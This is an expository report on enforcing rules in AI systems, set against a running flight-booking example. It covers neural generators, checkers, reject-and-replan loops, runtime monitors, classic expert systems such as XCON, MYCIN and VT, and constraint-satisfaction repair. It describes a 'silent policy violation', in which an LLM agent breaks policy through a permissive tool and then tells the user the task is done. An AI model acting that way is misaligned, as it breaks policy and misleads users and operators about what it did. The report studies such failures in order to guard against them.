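# Hard and soft enforcement of symbolic rules: expert systems, neural systems and designs that reject and replan

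## Rules, violations and three ways of enforcing them

In artificial intelligence, a symbolic rule is a condition that an output or action must meet, written so that a program can test it. "The fare is at most 300 euros" is such a rule, while "Book something reasonable" becomes one only when somebody defines "reasonable" as a number or a list. Researchers also call a rule a constraint, and they call an output or action that breaks a rule a violation.

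Engineers enforce rules on AI systems in three broad ways. They can write a program that works from the rules and stops when no permitted option remains. They can train or instruct a neural network to follow the rules, and tolerate any violations that remain. Or they can use a symbolic program to check a neural network's proposals, reject those that break the rules and have the network generate new ones.

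*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a company team's account of its own automation system, summarizes the usual contrast between symbolic and learned systems. People can verify a symbolic system against its rules, but it is brittle in situations the rules don't anticipate. Learned systems adapt to messy data but do not reliably keep hard rules. The team credits the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who held in 1991 that capable systems need both. This contrast is a fair starting point, but it describes typical components, and whether a rule holds depends on how the components are connected. Some expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules) repaired violations or weighed evidence instead of stopping, and some neural systems cannot produce an illegal output.

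### Four flights and two rules

In this example, a travel assistant must follow two rules: the fare must be at most 300 euros (R1), and the flight must arrive by 10:00 (R2). Four flights are on sale.

| Flight | Fare | Arrival | R1 | R2 | Probability that the generator picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 euros | 09:00 | broken | kept | 0.50 |
| B | 280 euros | 11:00 | kept | broken | 0.30 |
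| C | 290 euros | 09:40 | kept | kept | 0.15 |
| D | 250 euros | 07:00 | kept | kept | 0.05 |

The last column covers the generator, the component that proposes outputs or actions, which here is a neural network. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of numbers called weights. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by computing a probability for each possible token, picking one, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

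This procedure never looks up R1 or R2. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, makes the same point about networks that translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning: the token probabilities do not explicitly enforce the structure that a well-formed output needs. If the traveller typed both rules into the assistant's instructions, the probabilities will shift, but A can still have some probability. In the example, A and B together hold 0.80, so four in five unchecked picks break a rule. (The probabilities are invented to make the arithmetic easy.) Only C and D are legal. If both sold out, the problem would be infeasible, meaning that no option meets every rule.

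*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules about LLM agents, systems in which a language model selects and orders actions such as calls to a booking tool. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (a list of conditions) and an enforcement (the response to a violation). A violation occurs when the trigger event happens and every condition in the check is true. The conditions therefore describe what the rule forbids, and R1 becomes "before a booking, if the fare is above 300 euros, stop".

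R1 and R2 have to be two rules because a check catches a flight only when every condition in it holds. A single check containing both "fare above 300" and "arrival after 10:00" would catch only flights that are both too expensive and too late. None of the four flights is both, so A and B would pass. Units matter too, because comparing 290 with 300 means little unless both numbers are in euros. Grosvenor and colleagues have their rules engine work on records that carry types and units for this kind of reason.

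### Hard and soft enforcement

Hard enforcement never releases an output that breaks the written rule. Soft enforcement penalizes violations or makes them less likely but leaves them possible.

The standard soft device is a penalty, a cost that developers add to the training objective in proportion to how far or how often the network breaks a rule. Suppose that training with a penalty lowers the network's internal score for every illegal flight by an amount w. Networks commonly turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so the combined share of A and B becomes

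0.80·e^(−w) / (0.80·e^(−w) + 0.20).

The combined probability of A and B is the original 0.80 when w = 0, about 0.17 when w = 3 and about 0.03 when w = 5. It stays above zero for any finite w. A filter called a mask brings it to zero by deleting A and B from the list before the generator chooses, which leaves C with a probability of 0.75 and D with 0.25.

The calculation also favours the penalty, since it assumes that training lowered the score of every illegal flight, including flights unlike any in the training data. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) states the general limit: methods that penalise violations during training do not guarantee that the finished network keeps the constraint. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of systems that learn by trial and error, makes much the same distinction, with one class in between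 for methods that offer a probabilistic guarantee. Under the definitions used here, that middle class is soft, because a violation is still possible even if its probability is one in a million.

"Soft" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) uses "soft constraint" for a matter of style or preference, such as an aisle seat, that a plan should satisfy but can fail without being wrong. The trouble here arises because the traveller regards R1 and R2 as strict rules, not preferences, while their enforcement on the neural assistant is soft.

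Hard enforcement, for its part, promises nothing about usefulness. An assistant that never books anything keeps R1 and R2 perfectly.

### One request through each design

A rule program reads the timetable, rules out A because of its fare and B because of its arrival time, and is left with C and D. It chooses between them using a preference its author wrote down. "Cheapest first" gives D, which leaves very early in the morning. If both are sold out, the program returns nothing. Its weakness is that the author has to foresee everything it must handle. For example, it can't use a request to "get me there in time for breakfast with Anna" until somebody supplies a time.

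The neural assistant on its own can read that sentence, but its most likely pick is A. It sends the booking tool a well-formed request, the tool confirms that a seat exists and that the card works, and the assistant tells the traveller that everything is arranged. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls this a silent policy violation. It calls the kind of tool that allows it policy-permissive, meaning that the tool checks whether a request is well formed and leaves the wider policy to the model. The paper's example is an airline tool that confirms that a reservation exists and then cancels it, although the fare conditions forbid the cancellation. No error appears anywhere, and an operator who reads the transcript finds a polite conversation and a completed task.

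The third design puts a checker between the proposal and the booking to test the proposal against the rules before it takes effect. Reddy and colleagues define their checker as a function that takes the name of the tool, the details of the request and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". In the example, the generator proposes A, and the checker compares 340 with 300 and rejects it. No ticket is booked, and the generator receives the reason and proposes another flight. This may well be B, which fixes the fare but breaks R2, so the checker rejects it too. When the generator proposes C, the checker allows it.

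A reject-and-replan loop repeats until a proposal passes or the attempts run out. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for travel planning and similar scheduling tasks. One checker tests whether the answer has a readable format, then others test the constraints. The system stops after ten rounds if no answer has passed.

### Whether a violation gets through, and what happens after one

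People often confuse the question of whether a violation can get through with the question of what the system does after detecting one. Knowing that a system has a checker isn't enough to answer either question.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) separates systems that observe and report a violation from systems that observe and intervene, and notes that authors commonly call both "runtime monitoring". A monitor that only reports would write "R1 broken" in a log but would not stop the assistant from buying flight A.

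When a system does intervene, its response affects the answer to the first question. Wang and colleagues offer four responses: stop, ask the user, carry out an action fixed in advance, or hand the problem back to the language model so that it can plan a correction. Stopping lets nothing through. Asking the user lets A through whenever the user says yes. That may be excellent design, but the system is then enforcing a different rule, "no fare above 300 euros without approval", and R1 is no longer under hard enforcement. Handing the problem back is safe only if the checker also tests the second proposal. A system that checked only the first one could reject A and then book B.

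Some responses to a violation don't require a second proposal. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish action replacement, in which the system swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, from action projection, in which it takes the safe action closest to the original. C is the legal flight closest to A in both fare and arrival time, so a projecting system would book C without going back to the generator.

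A single system can respond to different violations in different ways. *Soteria* (2026), a planning system for LLM agents, sends the reason back to the model when it denies a call, halts everything when a call runs but doesn't produce its promised result, and silently drops any call made after the plan has reached its end. In one trace from the paper, the model is cancelling a booking and tries to skip a required check. The guard blocks the call and returns a list of available actions, and the model corrects itself over the next two steps.

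Reddy and colleagues chose to let the original request go ahead when the checker itself crashes, so that faulty checking code would not block legitimate work. This is a defensible choice for a customer-service tool, but it means that the guarantee holds only while the checking code runs without error.

### What a checker can get wrong

A false accept is a proposal that the checker passes but should have stopped, and a false reject is one that it stops but should have passed. A sound checker accepts only proposals that meet the written rules, but it may also reject some that meet them. Krasowski and colleagues describe this with nested sets. The actions that a system has verified as safe are a subset of all safe actions, which are a subset of all actions. The false rejects are the safe actions that the system has not verified as safe.

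Suppose the checker's author worries about delays and requires a scheduled arrival by 09:30. The checker now rejects C, a legal flight, and accepts D. It is sound, but it discards three quarters of the probability that the generator assigns to legal flights, because the generator picks C three times as often as D.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* attributes a loop's soundness to its checkers, and its completeness, roughly its ability to find a legal option where one exists, to the generator's ability to propose all the relevant candidates. False rejects also reduce completeness, because the loop can't return C if the checker keeps rejecting it, even when the generator reliably proposes it.

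Soundness does not rule out false accepts either, because it is defined relative to the written rule. Suppose flight C has a fare of 290 euros and charges 25 euros for a suitcase. R1 mentions only the fare, so a sound checker accepts the flight, and a traveller with a suitcase who wanted to spend at most 300 euros pays 315. The error lies in the rule, which omits the suitcase charge. A different error occurs if the fare has risen to 310 euros and the checker still reads 290 from an old copy of the database. The checker then accepts a flight that breaks R1 as written. Krasowski and colleagues make their guarantees conditional on a model that covers the relevant behaviour of the real system, and an outdated price list does not meet that condition.

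### The three moments at which a rule can act

A rule can apply during training, during generation, or after a proposal but before execution. Its wording can stay the same at all three stages.

Zhang uses the same automaton at each of these points. The automaton is a program that reads an output token by token and tracks what is still missing. In training, it identifies the tokens that would break the structure, and the training procedure penalises the network for the probability it gives them. During generation, the automaton restricts which token may come next. Afterwards, it tests the finished output, which the system can then keep, discard or repair.

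Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, do something similar with simulated robots and other agents. One of their rules permits a gripper to close only if its fingers are open, it is holding nothing and it has reached the block. The rule is hard under their "verifier", which applies it only when the trained agent acts, and under their "enforcer", which applies it during training as well. It is soft under their "learner", which trains a network to imitate the rules and then runs without a filter, so it can close the gripper at the wrong time.

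Training alone gives soft enforcement. Masking during generation and checking afterward can both give hard enforcement. A mask is applied while the output is still incomplete. A checker can evaluate the whole proposal, but rejecting a bad one wastes the work that went into it. An engineer can use all three methods together.

Enforcement also depends on how much of a plan the system checks before execution. Dantas and colleagues distinguish checking the complete plan from checking each action just before it runs. Suppose that flight A came as two tickets, at 180 and 160 euros, and that R1 applied to the total. Checking the whole plan would stop the purchase before either ticket was bought. Checking each ticket separately against 300 euros would pass both. Checking a running total would catch the problem at the second ticket, but the traveller would already own the first. Their survey also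 lists a third option, checking the record after the task is over, which can detect the 340-euro total but is too late to prevent the spending.

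## How rule-based expert systems meet a violated rule

Four well-known expert systems from the 1960s to the 1980s mostly did not fail as soon as a rule would be broken, contrary to a common account of such systems. DENDRAL discarded the candidate answers that broke a constraint and kept the rest. MYCIN weighed evidence for and against a conclusion, XCON changed a customer's order until it satisfied the rules, and VT revised an earlier design decision.

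### The cycle of a rule engine

A rule engine stores if-then rules and keeps the facts of the current case in a separate working memory. The engine compares the conditions of every rule with the facts, chooses one of the rules that match, and carries out its actions, which add, change or delete facts. Other rules may now match, so the engine starts again. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) calls this the recognize-act cycle. It ends when no rule matches or when an action stops the engine.

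McDermott's program configured VAX-11/780 computers for their manufacturer, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It was called both R1 and XCON, and this report uses XCON to avoid confusion with the fare rule R1. XCON took a customer's order and worked out whether it was complete and where each part belonged.

Nine of XCON's rules deal with assigning power supplies, and four of them are enough to show how the cycle works. Suppose XCON has put a unibus adaptor (a board that links the processor to peripheral devices) in a cabinet, and the order contains no spare power supply.

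1. One rule matches because no supply is available, and it adds a supply to the order.
2. An adaptor also needs a particular regulator, the H7101. A rule for adaptors matches because the order has none, and it adds one.
3. Two rules now match. One installs a supply for a board of any type, and the other installs a supply together with the regulator for an adaptor. The engine picks the rule for adaptors.

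The engine makes the last choice by a general policy. If one matching rule uses all the facts that another uses and some more, the engine picks the more specific rule, on the assumption that its author wrote it for this special situation. Often the choice makes no difference, for instance when two identical disk drives are waiting.

McDermott's shorter *R1* paper (1980) reports a test of XCON on 50 real orders, averaging about 90 parts each, in which the system applied 1,056 rules per order and needed 2.5 minutes of computing time.

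### Where the cycle goes wrong

The travel rules from the earlier example could run on the same kind of engine:

- If a flight costs more than 300 euros, mark it as excluded.
- If a flight arrives after 10:00, mark it as excluded.
- If a flight is not excluded and no cheaper one is left, book it.

Suppose flight D has sold out. At the start the engine has not excluded any flights, and B is the cheapest at 280 euros, so the booking rule matches at once. If the engine chooses the booking rule before the arrival rule, the traveller gets a flight that lands at 11:00, which breaks the arrival rule even though that rule was in memory. The author can prevent this by making the booking rule wait until the engine has tested every flight. McDermott did something similar on a larger scale by dividing the configuration task into subtasks. Each rule has a condition that names its subtask, so a rule for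 cabling cannot act while XCON is still filling cabinets.

Rules can also contradict each other, as "book the cheapest flight" and "book the traveller's usual airline" often do. The engine applies its selection policy and continues, without reporting the conflict unless the author wrote a rule to detect it.

When no rule matches, the engine treats the work as finished. McDermott's 1981 history of the project, *The Formative Years*, explains that he had expected to write extra rules to test whether each subtask had reached its goal. He didn't need them, because once none of a subtask's rules matched, XCON had done everything it could. This reasoning holds as long as the rules are complete. If the author forgot one, the engine still moves on, and the configuration lacks a part. A missing fact can have the same effect. If flight B has no arrival time on file, the condition "arrives after 10:00"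 does not match, and B stays on the list.

Sometimes a required condition cannot be met, as when C and D have both sold out. The engine has no built-in response, so the author has to supply one, such as an error message, a return to an earlier choice or a change to the request.

A rule engine may give no signal in a case that the rule writers did not foresee. For example, a flight that leaves in the evening and lands at 07:00 the next day passes a rule that compares only clock times. The engine can stop at a violation, but only if someone anticipated that violation and wrote the instruction to stop.

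### Discarding candidates

DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. The program used a method called generate and test. One part listed the structures that the atoms could form, subject to constraints, and another predicted each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the measured one.

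For example, the atoms in the formula C2H6O can form two molecules, ethanol and dimethyl ether. If the chemist has evidence of an oxygen–hydrogen group, the ether violates that constraint and is rejected, which leaves ethanol. If the chemist also requires a double bond between carbon and oxygen, no candidates remain, because neither molecule has one. Provided that the generator listed every possible structure, the empty list means that the formula or one of the constraints must be wrong.

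A wrong constraint is dangerous when it still leaves candidates on the list. If the chemist misreads the evidence and forbids the oxygen–hydrogen group, the program discards ethanol, the correct answer, and returns dimethyl ether, which satisfies every constraint.

The modern loop in which a checker tests a neural network's proposals developed from generate and test. McDermott contrasts generate and test with the method he used in XCON. XCON's rules for building a configuration include, in their conditions, the knowledge that other programs would use to test a candidate. For most of the task, the program therefore constructs a single configuration and never has to discard it, but it has no separate test to catch a mistake in those conditions.

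### Weighing evidence

MYCIN advised doctors on the diagnosis and treatment of meningitis and blood infections. It worked backward from a hypothesis, such as "the organism is a streptococcus", to the rules that could support it. It then looked for rules that could determine whether those rules' conditions held, and continued until it reached facts about the patient. Few of the rules were certain, and evidence against a hypothesis did not usually eliminate it. *The Certainty-Factor Model* describes the method that Shortliffe and Buchanan developed in the mid-1970s to handle this uncertainty, which later became the standard in rule-based systems.

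A certainty factor is a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), with 0 for no evidence either way. Some later tools use a wider scale; Purdue University's *Certainty Factors* gives −100 to 100 as an example. One of MYCIN's rules assigns a factor of 0.7 to the conclusion that an organism is streptococcus if it is Gram-positive, round and grows in chains. When the conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by that of the weakest condition, and it ignores the rule if that condition's factor is 0.2 or less.

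Two rules that bear on the same hypothesis, with factors x and y, combine as follows:

- If both are positive, the result is x + y(1 − x).
- If both are negative, the result is x + y(1 + x).
- If they have opposite signs, the result is (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)).

Suppose a second rule supports streptococcus with a certainty factor of 0.4. The combined factor is 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. A third rule then counts against it with −0.5, and the factor falls to (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. Streptococcus remains the leading hypothesis, but with less support. MYCIN tries every rule that bears on a hypothesis, even after one succeeds, and the order doesn't change the result.

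MYCIN's formula for opposite signs replaced an earlier one that totalled support and opposition separately, then subtracted the opposition from the support. Under the earlier formula, a single opposing rule of 0.8 could reduce the combined support of several rules from 0.999 to 0.199. This was just below the 0.2 threshold, so rules that depended on the conclusion would ignore it. The newer formula gives 0.995. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, admit that MYCIN's development was slow and did not always move forward.

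The certainty factors also lacked a settled meaning. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN’s Certainty Factors* shows that their original definition is inconsistent with the functions that combine them. The paper proposes defining them instead by the properties a combining function should have. An unlimited number of probabilistic interpretations fit this definition, all of them transformations of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

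One transformation that works sets the factor to 1 − 1/λ when the likelihood ratio λ is at least 1, and to λ − 1 when it is smaller. The three rules above then have ratios of 3.33, 1.67 and 0.5. Their product is 2.78, and 1 − 1/2.78 is 0.64, the same answer as before. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, so the original calculation implicitly assumes this too. If the 0.4 rule merely restates evidence the 0.7 rule already used, the combined value for the two should still be 0.7, but MYCIN would report 0.82 without indicating the double counting.

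Under the definitions used here, most of this is soft enforcement. The exception is a factor of −1, which gives −1 when combined with any positive factor below 1, so a rule with that factor acts as a veto. If one rule assigns a hypothesis a factor of 1 and another assigns it −1, the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined, and the program's author must specify a result for that case.

### Changing the order to fit the rules

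A violation in XCON usually meant that the customer had forgotten something. One rule allowed at most seven "slave" tape drives for each "master" drive. When an order exceeded that ratio, XCON added a part that turned a slave into a master. If parts needed different voltages, XCON substituted compatible ones. Of its 480 configuration rules, 127 dealt with missing prerequisites, mostly by adding them.

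XCON looked for problems in an order before placing any components. Human configurers tended to assume that an order was fine and deal with problems as they arose, which saved time on good orders but sometimes forced them to redo earlier work.

One subtask did require backtracking. XCON had to place circuit boards in boxes, subject to firm limits on slot types, power, panel space and supporting boards. It also had to keep the boards as close as possible to a preferred sequence, which depended on their priority and speed. The firm limits alone would have caused no trouble, because the rules could build a configuration that satisfied them step by step. The sequence was elastic, and McDermott handled it with a list of retreats:

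1. Estimate the space, and if there is enough, try the preferred sequence.
2. If that fails, try again with small departures from the sequence wherever they save space.
3. If that fails, allow any departure that saves space.
4. If the boards still don't fit, add another box to the order and start the subtask again.

XCON rarely tried more than two unsuccessful sequences. It never broke a firm limit to avoid adding a box, and it could always add another because its rules did not include the customer's budget.

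In July 1980 a manager at one of DEC's assembly plants complained that XCON was less helpful than it could be because it completed every incomplete order. The plant normally assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the rest as spares. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and the plant could not use XCON's diagrams for those. McDermott was surprised, since completing orders was one of the main reasons for building the program. XCON had followed all its written rules but broken the plant's unwritten rule against assembling parts the customer hadn't agreed to buy. The team changed XCON to configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out the parts whose prerequisites were missing.

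### Going back to the decision that caused the problem

XCON avoided most backtracking because McDermott found an order of work in which later decisions did not upset earlier ones. Elevator design does not allow such an order. Marcus, Stout and McDermott (1988) describe VT, a program that Westinghouse Elevator Company used to design elevators. Where possible, VT postpones a decision until all the information that constrains it is available. For many decisions this is impossible, so VT makes a plausible approximation and refines it.

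Hoist cables show why. The number of cables depends on the load, and the load includes the cables. With invented numbers, the procedure runs like this:

1. VT proposes three cables. The total load is 3,600 kg, or 1,200 kg per cable.
2. A constraint allows at most 1,000 kg per cable, so the program detects a violation.
3. The knowledge base lists a fix for this constraint: add one cable.
4. VT changes the number to four and recalculates the values that depend on it. The extra cable weighs 60 kg, so the total is 3,660 kg and each cable carries 915 kg. The width of the door does not depend on the cables and stays as it was.
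5. The load is now acceptable, but the chosen machine has a pulley with only three grooves. This violates another constraint, whose own fix is to choose the next larger machine.

This is a form of dependency-directed backtracking. The program records which decisions it derived each value from, and after a violation it returns to a decision that contributed to the problem. The simpler alternative, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent decision first, even if it is unrelated to the violation. If VT had made ten unrelated decisions after choosing the cables, each with three options, a chronological search could try 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of door trim and lighting before changing the cables. VT also uses an engineer's advice on what to change, which is why the article's title calls the method "knowledge-based" backtracking.

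Stored fixes can run out or undo each other. An elevator relies on friction between the cables and the pulley, and the cables can slip if the car is too light. Suppose one fix removes weight from the car when the cables are overloaded, and another adds weight when they slip. A program that applies each fix whenever its constraint fails could alternate between the two forever. Marcus and colleagues built VT with SALT, a tool for acquiring knowledge from experts. SALT also analyses the knowledge base to assess whether the fixes are likely to converge on a solution, so the engineers could look for such loops before one occurred in a design for a customer's building.

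VT is the clearest example of an expert system that repairs violations instead of failing on them, but it can use only the fixes its engineers stored. If the only listed fix for an overloaded cable is to add a cable, VT will not try a lighter floor for the car.

### Brittleness, and what a trace can explain

In the late 1980s, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that expert systems are brittle, performing like specialists within a narrow field but failing abruptly just outside it because they have no general knowledge to fall back on. A person who meets a strange case can reason from common sense or by analogy with something familiar. The usual example is a program for skin diseases that is given a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles. This anecdote illustrates the point well but doesn't show how often such failures happen in use.

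Rule-based expert systems had few alternatives when a rule was violated, for practical reasons. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes a middle category of programs that rely mostly on experts' ready-made tactics. Programs that reason from first principles could in theory handle more unexpected situations, but they took such small reasoning steps that they were usually too slow for large real problems, and only researchers used them.

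XCON's record is better evidence than the car, because DEC counted the errors. In October and November 1979, six experts examined its output on the 50 most recent orders and found 12 mistakes. If these fell in 12 different orders, 38 of the 50, or 76%, were right the first time. The experts were impressed, and all but two of the mistakes concerned finer details than human configurers normally worked out. After McDermott corrected the rules, XCON configured all the faulty orders correctly.

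DEC then expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right before long. From May to December 1980, however, the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of them. McDermott says that the causes divided fairly evenly among five classes:

- wrong descriptions of parts in the database
- wrong rules
- missing rules
- errors in the data that people entered
- confusion on the part of the person who reported the problem

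If each faulty order had only one cause, wrong rules, missing rules and wrong part descriptions would each account for errors in about 8% of orders. Wrong and missing rules together would account for about 16%. These figures are rough and exclude unnoticed errors, but they still show how a program can fail on cases other than those its author tuned it on. McDermott attributed the errors to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders by the end of the test.

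Defenders of rule-based systems reply that an engineer can at least trace a refusal or error to a named rule. McDermott did this with XCON. When an expert criticised a configuration, he looked for the rule responsible, asked which of its conditions was wrong, and then corrected the rule or split it into two that distinguished the cases. MYCIN could display the rules involved when a doctor asked why it had requested a fact or how it had reached a conclusion. A neural network has no comparable list of conditions to correct.

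The reply is strongest for rules that exist and have fired. A missing rule doesn't appear in the trace, and about a fifth of XCON's problem reports came from missing knowledge. If the author had never written the two special rules for adaptors and their regulator, the general rule would install the power supply on its own. Every step in the trace would look correct, so somebody who knows about regulators would have to notice the gap.

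XCON's rules checked the limits on power, slots and space as the program built a configuration. If the rules and data were correct, the configuration would comply with those limits. But the program could not detect a part that drew more power than its database entry stated.

### The price of coverage

Wider coverage required more rules, and most of them handled special cases. XCON's first version could already configure simple orders. Its knowledge tripled over the next five months, and McDermott observed that the system needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

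| Date | Number of rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | The prototype configured simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Experts had supplied the special cases |
| June 1980 | about 500 | A rewrite had removed redundant rules |
| December 1980 | about 850 | The team had added new abilities and about 100 rules prompted by problem reports |
| 1987 | 6,200 | XCON had been growing for seven years |

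In the early years, McDermott found it easy to add rules, often without changing the existing ones. But the accumulated rules were harder to understand. They overlapped, and in some places many rules did what one general rule could have done. This is why the 1980 rewrite took four months of labour and ended with a third fewer rules.

By the end of that year DEC had a group of 12 people working on the program. Five of them maintained and extended the rules, and they had taken about three months on average to become proficient in the programming language. Others kept the descriptions of parts up to date, because a correct rule could act on wrong or missing data when a new product was introduced.

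Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about 50% of XCON's rules changed each year. With 6,200 rules, that is about 60 changed rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing its successor in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

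## What symbolic systems do when the rules cannot all be met

Suppose flights C and D have sold out. Flight A costs 340 euros, 40 more than the fare rule R1 allows, and flight B lands at 11:00, an hour after the deadline in R2. Under purely hard enforcement, the assistant returns nothing, and the traveller never learns that raising the fare limit by 40 euros or extending the deadline by an hour would have made a flight available.

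The elevator program VT handled such conflicts with stored fixes, which helped only where an engineer had foreseen the conflict. Research on constraint satisfaction produced more general methods. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values may go together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. In the travel example, the only variable is the flight, its remaining values are A and B, and each rule excludes one of them, so no solution exists. A program can then report which rules conflict, add up each option's violations and pick the option with the smallest total, rank the rules, or solve a weaker problem.

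### Naming the conflict

A minimal conflict set is a set of rules that no option fully satisfies, but where removing any one rule would let some option satisfy the rest. R1 and R2 form such a set because flight B satisfies only R1 and flight A satisfies only R2. If both flights are non-stop, adding a rule that requires a non-stop flight leaves the set in conflict but no longer minimal. A message that names only R1 and R2 shows the traveller which rules to reconsider.

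The obvious way to find a minimal conflict is to remove each rule in turn and leave it out if the conflict remains. This takes one test per rule, and each test may be a long search. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain algorithm, published in 2004, reduces the number of tests by working on blocks of rules. For example, the traveller might have four rules, in the order fare, cabin bag, arrival and non-stop, where both flights allow a cabin bag and are non-stop.

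1. The algorithm splits the list in half and tests the fare and cabin-bag rules. Flight B satisfies both, so at least one rule in the second half must belong to the conflict.
2. It adds the arrival rule. No flight satisfies all three, so the conflict includes arrival and doesn't need the non-stop rule.
3. It keeps arrival and goes back to the first half. Flight A satisfies arrival alone, but no flight satisfies arrival and fare. The algorithm drops the cabin-bag rule and reports fare and arrival.

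QuickXplain needs far fewer tests than removing rules one at a time when there are many rules, but only slightly fewer when there are four. It finds a conflict of k rules among n in at most about 2k·log₂(n/k) + 2k tests. For two conflicting rules among 1,024, that is 40 tests, compared with 1,024 when removing rules one at a time.

There may be more than one conflict. If the traveller also insists on a free suitcase and neither flight includes one, the suitcase rule is a minimal conflict by itself. A program that reported only the clash between fare and arrival would lead the traveller to raise the fare limit and still find no suitable flight. The traveller needs a correction set, a set of rules whose removal makes the problem solvable. It must contain at least one rule from every minimal conflict, so here it would be the suitcase rule plus either fare or arrival. Walter, Felfernig and Küchlin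 examine an algorithm that finds a correction set from a strict ranking of the user's requirements in *Inverse QUICKXPLAIN vs. MAXSAT*.

### Weighing the violations

Naming the conflict leaves the choice between A and B open. Weighted constraint satisfaction settles it by attaching a cost to each violation and choosing the option x with the lowest total:

cost(x) = w₁·v₁(x) + w₂·v₂(x)

Here v₁ is the number of euros above 300, v₂ is the number of minutes after 10:00, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. A rule that the program must never break gets an infinite penalty.

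At one point per euro and one point per minute, flight A has a penalty of 40 points and flight B has 60, so the program books A. If each minute counts for half a point instead, B's penalty falls to 30 and the program books B, although the flights are the same. The decision changes at two thirds of a point per minute, where both penalties are 40.

MaxSAT (short for maximum satisfiability) applies this idea to formulas in logic. The rules are written as clauses, each either true or false for a given option. In the partial weighted version, the program must satisfy all the compulsory clauses and maximise the total weight of the other clauses it satisfies. The clause "the fare is at most 300 euros" fails in the same way at 301 euros as at 900, so with equal weights A and B tie. An author who cares about the size of the excess can add clauses for 310, 320 and 330 euros. Flight A then breaks four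 clauses, and a flight at 301 euros breaks one.

Adding the points also makes violations interchangeable. If each violation counts for one point, a 300-euro flight that lands 40 minutes late gets the same penalty as A, whether or not the traveller sees them as equal.

### Ranking the rules

*Constraint hierarchies* (Borning, Freeman-Benson and Wilson, 1992) describes a scheme in which programmers label each constraint as required or as preferred, with any number of strengths of preference. This suits travellers who know that the fare matters more than the arrival time but can't say what a minute is worth. Required constraints must hold, but if a preferred one can't, the program continues without raising an error.

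*Solving Soft Constraints for Multi-Criteria Ethical Reasoning* (Hosobe and Satoh, 2024) formalizes this by sorting constraints into levels H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on, from most to least important. An error function returns 0 when an option meets a constraint and a larger number the further it falls short. The program first discards every option with an error in H₀, the required level. Among the rest, one option beats another if it does better at the most important level where they don't tie.

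Flight B has a fare error of 0 and flight A has one of 40. With the fare rule R1 in H₁ and the arrival rule R2 in H₂, the program chooses B without comparing arrival times. If the arrival rule came first, the program would choose A.

A strict ranking can be too strict because it treats any breach of a higher rule as worse than any breach of a lower one. A new flight at 301 euros that landed at 09:30 would lose to B, even if B landed at midnight. Weights can imitate the ranking, but they have to cover the worst case. If a flight can be up to 1,440 minutes late at one point per minute, and a single cent above the fare limit must outweigh that, R1 needs a weight of more than 144,000 points per euro. Weights are easier to set for rules that an option either keeps or breaks, since with weights of 4, 2 and 1 the first rule outweighs the other two together. Walter and colleagues prove more generally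 that their ranked repair problem and partial weighted MaxSAT each reduce to the other. In practice, ranking and weighting differ in whether someone has to supply an order or a set of numbers.

Designers sometimes can't even agree on how to rank the rules. Hosobe and Satoh allow a partial ranking, take every complete ranking compatible with it, and return each option that wins under at least one of them. If nobody has ranked fare against arrival, the program returns both A and B. Their example is a job-recommendation service that sends customer data through intermediate computers, some of them outside the European Union. They group its six ethical norms under privacy, fairness and performance. All the rankings they consider lead to the same dataset and processing method, and only the route differs. The privacy norms favour one intermediate computer and the performance norm favours another,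 so the designers can limit their discussion to that choice.

### Weakening the problem

*Partial constraint satisfaction* (Freuder and Wallace, 1992) describes programs that look for a solution to a similar but easier problem when the original has no solution or would take too long to solve. The simplest version satisfies as many constraints as possible. That doesn't help choose between A and B, which break one rule each.

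*Guide to Constraint Programming* (Barták, 1998) describes a general model that uses a collection of alternative problems and a measure of their distance from the original. One problem is weaker than another if it keeps all the other's solutions and possibly adds more. An acceptable answer is a weakened problem whose distance from the original is below a set limit, together with a solution to it. The answer is optimal if no solvable alternative is closer. If no solvable alternative falls within the limit, the program still returns nothing.

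Barták lists four ways to weaken a problem. Applied to travel, they look like this:

- Enlarge the domain of a variable, for example by including flights from a second airport.
- Loosen a constraint, for example by raising the fare limit to 340 euros.
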